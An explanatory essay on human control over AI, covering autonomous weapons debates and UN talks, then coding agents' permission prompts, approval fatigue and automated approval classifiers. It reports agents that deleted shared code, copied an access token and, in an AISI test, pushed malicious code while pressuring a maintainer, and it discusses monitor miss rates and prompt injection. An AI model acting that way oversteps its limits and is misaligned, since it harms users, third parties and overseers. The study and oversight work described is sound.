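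The objection that machines kill people without considering them individually also applies to a gunner who shells a trench. If machines killed fewer civilians, requiring a human decision would mean that some people died so that others could have a more dignified death, and the people who died as a result might not have agreed to that. The dignity argument doesn't apply to shooting down a missile. It is stronger against a system that picks out named people from data about them, for much the same reasons that support individual justice.

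A second argument comes from the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Whether an attack meets these rules can change within minutes if a bus stops beside the target. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a commander can make this judgement in advance by limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act. That is convincing for a ship's gun that fires only at fast missiles over open sea, but much less so for a drone that searches a city for hours, because the commander can't foresee who will be there.

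The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes, because its programmers and commander might not have been able to predict them, and punishing a machine is pointless. The best reply is to hold commanders responsible for using a weapon they can't predict, and states responsible for whatever their forces do. Having a person in the decision doesn't guarantee accountability either. People took part in both Patriot shootings, and Central Command disciplined no one for shooting down the F/A-18. Blaming the crews would also have been unfair, since they mostly did what the Army had taught them.

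### Arguments for delegation

Speed is the best reason to delegate missile defence to algorithms, but it doesn't necessarily justify delegating attacks on people. Speed can also be dangerous if both sides delegate, because two automatic systems could exchange fire before anyone learned that the first shot was a mistake.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the battery had had no soldiers in it and its commander had been willing to lose it. But the battery's computer had also misclassified their aircraft as a missile. Unlike a frightened soldier's single mistake, a faulty classification rule can cause the same error in every unit that uses it, and an enemy can learn to exploit it. Arkin's claim should therefore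 be tested for each weapon and setting, though tests can't cover every trick an enemy may try.

Autonomous weapons can also keep soldiers out of danger, and a drone that chooses its own target can keep operating when the enemy jams its radio link. Governments owe their soldiers that protection. Critics answer that autonomous weapons may simply move the risk to civilians, and that leaders may go to war more readily if few of their own people will die. The protection isn't certain either, because automated weapons can hit their own side, as when Patriot missiles killed three coalition airmen.

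### What American policy requires

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. American officials have told the UN that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

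The directive's main safeguard is a requirement that senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, after checking matters including testing and training. Systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack under an operator's supervision are exempt, which would cover much of what the Patriot does. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive's flexible wording makes sense for missile defence, but it would also let the department call 20 seconds appropriate for selecting a person as a target. A minimum standard for what the person reviewing a target must check would address this problem better than a minimum time.

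A more definite commitment covers nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification, and it leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning systems that inform the decision.

A leader with full control over a country's missiles could still launch them because of a false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. He could make a sound decision to override the system because he had a second source of information and a reason to doubt the satellite warning.

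### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and blinding lasers. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

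The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. All 128 parties have to agree, so any one of them can block a decision. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters weakened their text overnight to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, supporters had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions.

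Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States in his headline. The diplomats whom The Guardian interviewed accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans were looking for a compromise. Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president said the work should clarify which weapons the laws of war already allow states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

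In September, the American and Russian delegations removed from the text a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reports in *Росія не зняла заперечень*. This earlier change may matter more to human control than the dispute over "negotiate". Such a rule would apply directly to systems like the one the Israeli officers described, though a 20-second check might satisfy it unless the text also specified what the person had to verify.

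Supporters could instead write a treaty elsewhere, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. They could then agree on stricter rules, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. A treaty without them would still bind the many countries that buy or develop such weapons, and might make their use less acceptable.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to limit how the military could use them. It had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to 200 million dollars, and it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

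Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and wrote that fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. He objected that current AI models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and he offered to work with the department on improving them. His objection is based on the risk of error rather than on human dignity, so it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

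The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied the same day that the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed less about present plans than about who should be able to change them. The department can revise or waive Directive 3000.09, which is its own policy, but it would need Anthropic's consent to change a contract. On the other hand, voters can remove the government that runs the department, but they have no say over a company's terms.

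On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which would keep it out of defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had issued two designations under separate laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges thought that interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war outweighed the financial harm to one company. At that point, Anthropic could work with other agencies but was still excluded from the department's contracts, and neither court had ruled on whether the use of a weapon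 requires a human decision.

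## Approving the actions of AI agents

Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI models weren't reliable enough to attack targets without a person, but it has been removing human approvals from its coding product, Claude Code. The two positions are compatible, because a bad change to a program is usually much easier to undo than a missile strike. A coding agent can still do lasting damage, for example by deleting a company's customer records, so its makers have to decide which actions need a person's consent and whether asking for it helps.

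### What an agent does and when it asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running programs or sending messages. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why the checkout page is slow. The agent searches the shop's code, runs some tests, changes a few lines and retests the page. Each step depends on the result of the last, so the developer can't know in advance everything the agent will do. It may try to install new software or look something up in the shop's live database.

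A permission prompt pauses the agent before such a step. The screen shows the agent's next command, and the developer can allow it once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse. The command runs only if she allows it, so she is in the loop.

Developers usually also review the code that an agent writes, but the prompts are still useful because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Many developers check the code more carefully than the commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

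Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents within the company in which agents overstepped. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, another copied an engineer's access token onto a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent pursued the user's goal but went further than the user intended. Agents can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file (prompt injection).

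Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of about a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. Many of those were probably harmless, such as emails to customers, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four irreversible ones.

### What users do with the prompts

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they approve one action after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users click without reading. The percentage alone can't prove that, because most commands are routine and deserve approval.

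To support its interpretation, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. This shows that users are willing to disagree with the agent, but a plan is easier to disagree with than a single action. It is written in ordinary language, it comes up once, and a user may reject it just because she prefers a different approach.

A command can be hard to judge even for someone who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some cases involved both. Prompts typically show the command and leave the user to work out how it will affect their files.

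Many users get rid of approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About half of active command-line users have written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Without an automated check, therefore, an agent's actions would often go unchecked.

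People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary, which would put them on the loop. It argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

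The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. Users interrupted most often to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted customer records.

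Warning people about the risks may not make them more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. Knowing about the risks probably isn't the cause, since heavy users may be more likely both to hear about incidents and to tire of approval prompts. The participants were also volunteers describing their own habits.

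*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide whether to approve an agent's actions, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A developer who has approved the same kind of command 40 times may never have decided that she trusts it. Companies should therefore be careful about using past approvals to decide what an agent may do in future.

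### A dangerous command among the routine ones

In 2026, Anthropic tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

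Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

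| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

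The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may instead have clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. They may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may not have cared.

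It would have been reasonable for the testers not to care, because they were working in an environment set up for the study and had no project or customers of their own to lose. A developer whose shop depends on the database has much more reason to read a command that would erase it. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for people doing their own work, but finding out by how much would require testing them.

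Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it benefits if users accept the change. It chose which commands counted as "clearly dangerous", and a classifier will do well on the kinds of danger its makers had in mind. Even so, these weaknesses would have to be severe to reverse a difference as large as 13.6% versus 89%.

### The cases that the classifier missed

An earlier test in Anthropic's engineering account used more realistic cases. The company collected 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped during an employee's work, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% missed in the later study. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions at the time, which shows that people do sometimes stop an agent when the work is their own.

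In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems also missed some oversteps when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

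In these cases, only the developer knows what she meant. That is a better reason to consult her than the hope that a person will notice danger. It also suggests that the agent could ask whether she wants to overwrite the old versions permanently, instead of asking whether to run a technical command.

The 2026 study planted only dangerous commands, so its results don't show how often either check would block a safe one. In the earlier test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would block about five safe actions for each dangerous one it stopped. That ratio easily satisfies the break-even condition as long as a dangerous action does much more harm than a wrong block, after which the agent usually just has to try once more.

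Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This comparison may make manual approval look worse than it is, because some developers switch to it for their most dangerous work. Those sessions could have gone wrong more often even if the people in them were more careful. An AI model graded the sessions, which came only from users who had agreed to share their data.

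Two outside organisations tested the system against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied simulated attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against the three newest Claude models with the classifier switched on. But only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the newest models without the classifier, so the result suggests that the models resist these attacks but provides almost no evidence about what the classifier adds.

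The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But Willison (2026) points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through, and wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would limit the damage when both the classifier and the user miss a mistake.

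Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers rely on. One study casts doubt on this advice, because even fresh reviewers approved most of the dangerous commands. The advice may still be right, since an engineer who examines one important change to her own system knows more and has more at stake than a paid tester. But the study did not measure how well such engineers do, so companies that follow the advice should test their own staff before relying on them.

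### How automated approval works

Anthropic calls its replacement for approval prompts "auto mode". It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. In this mode, a model separate from the agent decides on most of the requests that a user would otherwise have to answer.

The agent does not need the classifier's approval to read or search files, edit files inside the project's folder, or run commands that the user has allowed through narrow rules. Auto mode disables rules broad enough to let any program run, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier.

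The classifier checks the rest in two stages. A fast filter, which leans towards blocking, clears most actions. If it flags one, the model reasons about it more carefully and decides again. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but raised the share of real oversteps that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed oversteps in return for far fewer interruptions. A bank that used an agent to move money might reasonably make the opposite tradeoff.

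When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system escalates to the user. If no user is present, it stops the agent.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a check at the edge of a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely. The agent needs approval from a reviewing model only to do something outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. In the paper's example from inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after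 the other three.

Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. Clicking through them at ten seconds each would take two hours, which a developer could do but would learn little from. Reading them at one minute each would take 12 hours, which few employers would pay for.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation gives the rules in more detail:

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
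|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project, narrow exceptions | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewing model sees | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
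| How the user can override a refusal | Give the go-ahead; for the strictest rules, leave auto mode or run the command herself | Approve one more attempt at that exact action, which the model reviews again |

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't influence the decision, and reports that including them made the results worse. OpenAI gives its reviewer more of the context, which should help it tell whether an unusual action makes sense. The published results don't show which approach is better, because each company used its own tests. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, but the cases were artificial.

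With OpenAI's override, the reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't allow users to permit that kind of action. Employers can set the policy, so a company can stop a tired employee from approving the transfer of its secrets. When the policy is wrong, the employee needs some other way to reach a person with authority.

Both systems also escalate based on the dangers the reviewing model detects. A developer hears about an agent the model has blocked three times in a row, but not about a dangerous action the model classified as safe. OpenAI adds that its reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. OpenAI calls for separate monitoring to do that.

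In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. Its published safety data come only from Claude Code. Anthropic acknowledged in its February study that software is unusually easy to check. Programmers can run tests and restore an earlier version, but users can't unsend a message that an agent has sent for them. Anthropic should publish separate results for other kinds of work before users assume that auto mode's check is equally reliable there.

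### Why companies want fewer approvals

Automated approval lets agents work much longer without human intervention. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning he found three proposed code changes. Under the old default, the agent would have waited all night for someone to approve its next command.

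Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more proposed changes. The most productive teams may be the quickest to adopt it, so the mode may not have caused the whole difference. Proposed changes are also an imperfect measure of useful work, because somebody has to review them and some will be poor.

Reviewers can also cost more than the AI. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer-service agent at a bank. Tokens, the units of text by which companies pay for AI models, account for another 20% to 25%. Halving spending on oversight would therefore cut the variable cost by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut it by only 10% to 12.5%, which is why a company looking for savings would start with its reviewers. These are a consulting firm's estimates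 for one kind of work, and McKinsey notes that tokens cost much more in tasks such as writing code.

When banks use agents to sign up new customers, McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of cases, and it advises redesigning the work so that fewer exceptions arise. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that banks should place human checks according to risk and find out whether they change outcomes. He rightly adds that a check may be worth keeping for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

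An agent can save one person time while putting others at risk. If it deletes the online shop's records, the developer will have to deal with the problem, but customers may lose their orders. Some engineers whom Vorwerck interviewed seem to allow for this. One returns to manual approval when he works on live infrastructure, and two others require the agent to get their approval before it communicates with colleagues. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most. Their approach is still good because it keeps a person involved when an action is hard to reverse or affects somebody who hasn't agreed to the risk.

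### The case for helping the reviewer

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi agree that people approve too much without thinking, but they blame the way companies design agents. They argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent takes attention, judgment and knowledge of the work, and that using agents weakens all three. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". For example, a developer who no longer writes code gradually gets worse at recognising bad code. This is Bainbridge's argument about automation applied to agents.

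They think agents make the problem worse because the user has to do two jobs at once. She has to finish her task while checking a fast stream of commands, plans and results for reasons to stop. The agent's design supports the first job much better than the second, and users will approve a lot of actions when approving is easier than investigating.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could affect the AI's training. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident, and the company treats her approval as a sign of success, training may favour confident plans over sound ones. Later users would then find it even harder to notice a problem. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it depends on what companies use for training. A company could avoid much of the danger by independently checking a sample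 of approved actions before training on them.

They propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The user records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Monitoring of the oversight | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches |
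| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Job design | The reviewer isn't someone who benefits from approving |

Several of these remedies are compatible with automated approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for things that don't require judgment, and limits on what an agent may do without asking. They disagree with Anthropic about the person who approves the agent's actions. Anthropic mostly responds to inattentive approval by asking her less often, while Mitchell and colleagues want employers to keep her able to answer well. A company that asks her less often still needs their remedies because she gets less practice, as Bainbridge warned.

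The remedies take up time that companies adopted agents to save. A developer who spends one day a week coding without AI gives up some of the gain, and users may dislike a product that makes them stop and think. Monitoring reviewers can also turn into surveillance of employees, as Mitchell and colleagues admit. An employer could reduce that danger by keeping the results out of performance reviews and using them to change the workload or the prompts.

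Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because busy users rarely read them closely. These are good answers, but they don't establish how much skill people lose. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, other uses of AI such as essay writing, and developers' own accounts. The testers' decline over a single session shows fatigue, which a break might cure. To measure a lasting loss, researchers would have to test the same developers over months, with and without agents.

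Wu and colleagues found that developers want more than reliability before they give agents more freedom. In more than half of their answers on this point, developers asked for clear limits, visible actions or a way to undo what the agent had done. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. This improvement would take little work and would help a busy developer see which of her many prompts need closer attention.

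### A maintainer who refused

Someone outside the company that runs an agent may also be able to stop it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described such a case in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether agents could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, neither of which reflects how the public uses these models.

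In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and tried to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm.

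AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the tests within about an hour. But nobody had been watching the agents' actions in real time, so AISI could not block individual actions. It concluded that in several cases the outcome had depended on "human vigilance" and that the margin had been narrow. It is now restricting internet access during such tests and adding monitoring that can stop an agent while it is working.

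The maintainer had several advantages over the testers in Anthropic's study. The maintainer was protecting a real project, could take time to decide, and had full authority to say no. The code also came from a stranger, which is a reason for suspicion that developers don't have when their own agents ask for permission. But one success doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code, and a maintainer who was fooled might not know it.

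Maintainers may also become less strict as agents send them more work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about all code.

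Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code also deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments, and the makers of these agents updated them during 2025. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they couldn't rule out that it had improved. They suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check after a long run of approvals. A project that counted the faults found in those second checks could also learn whether its reviewers were approving more because the code had improved.
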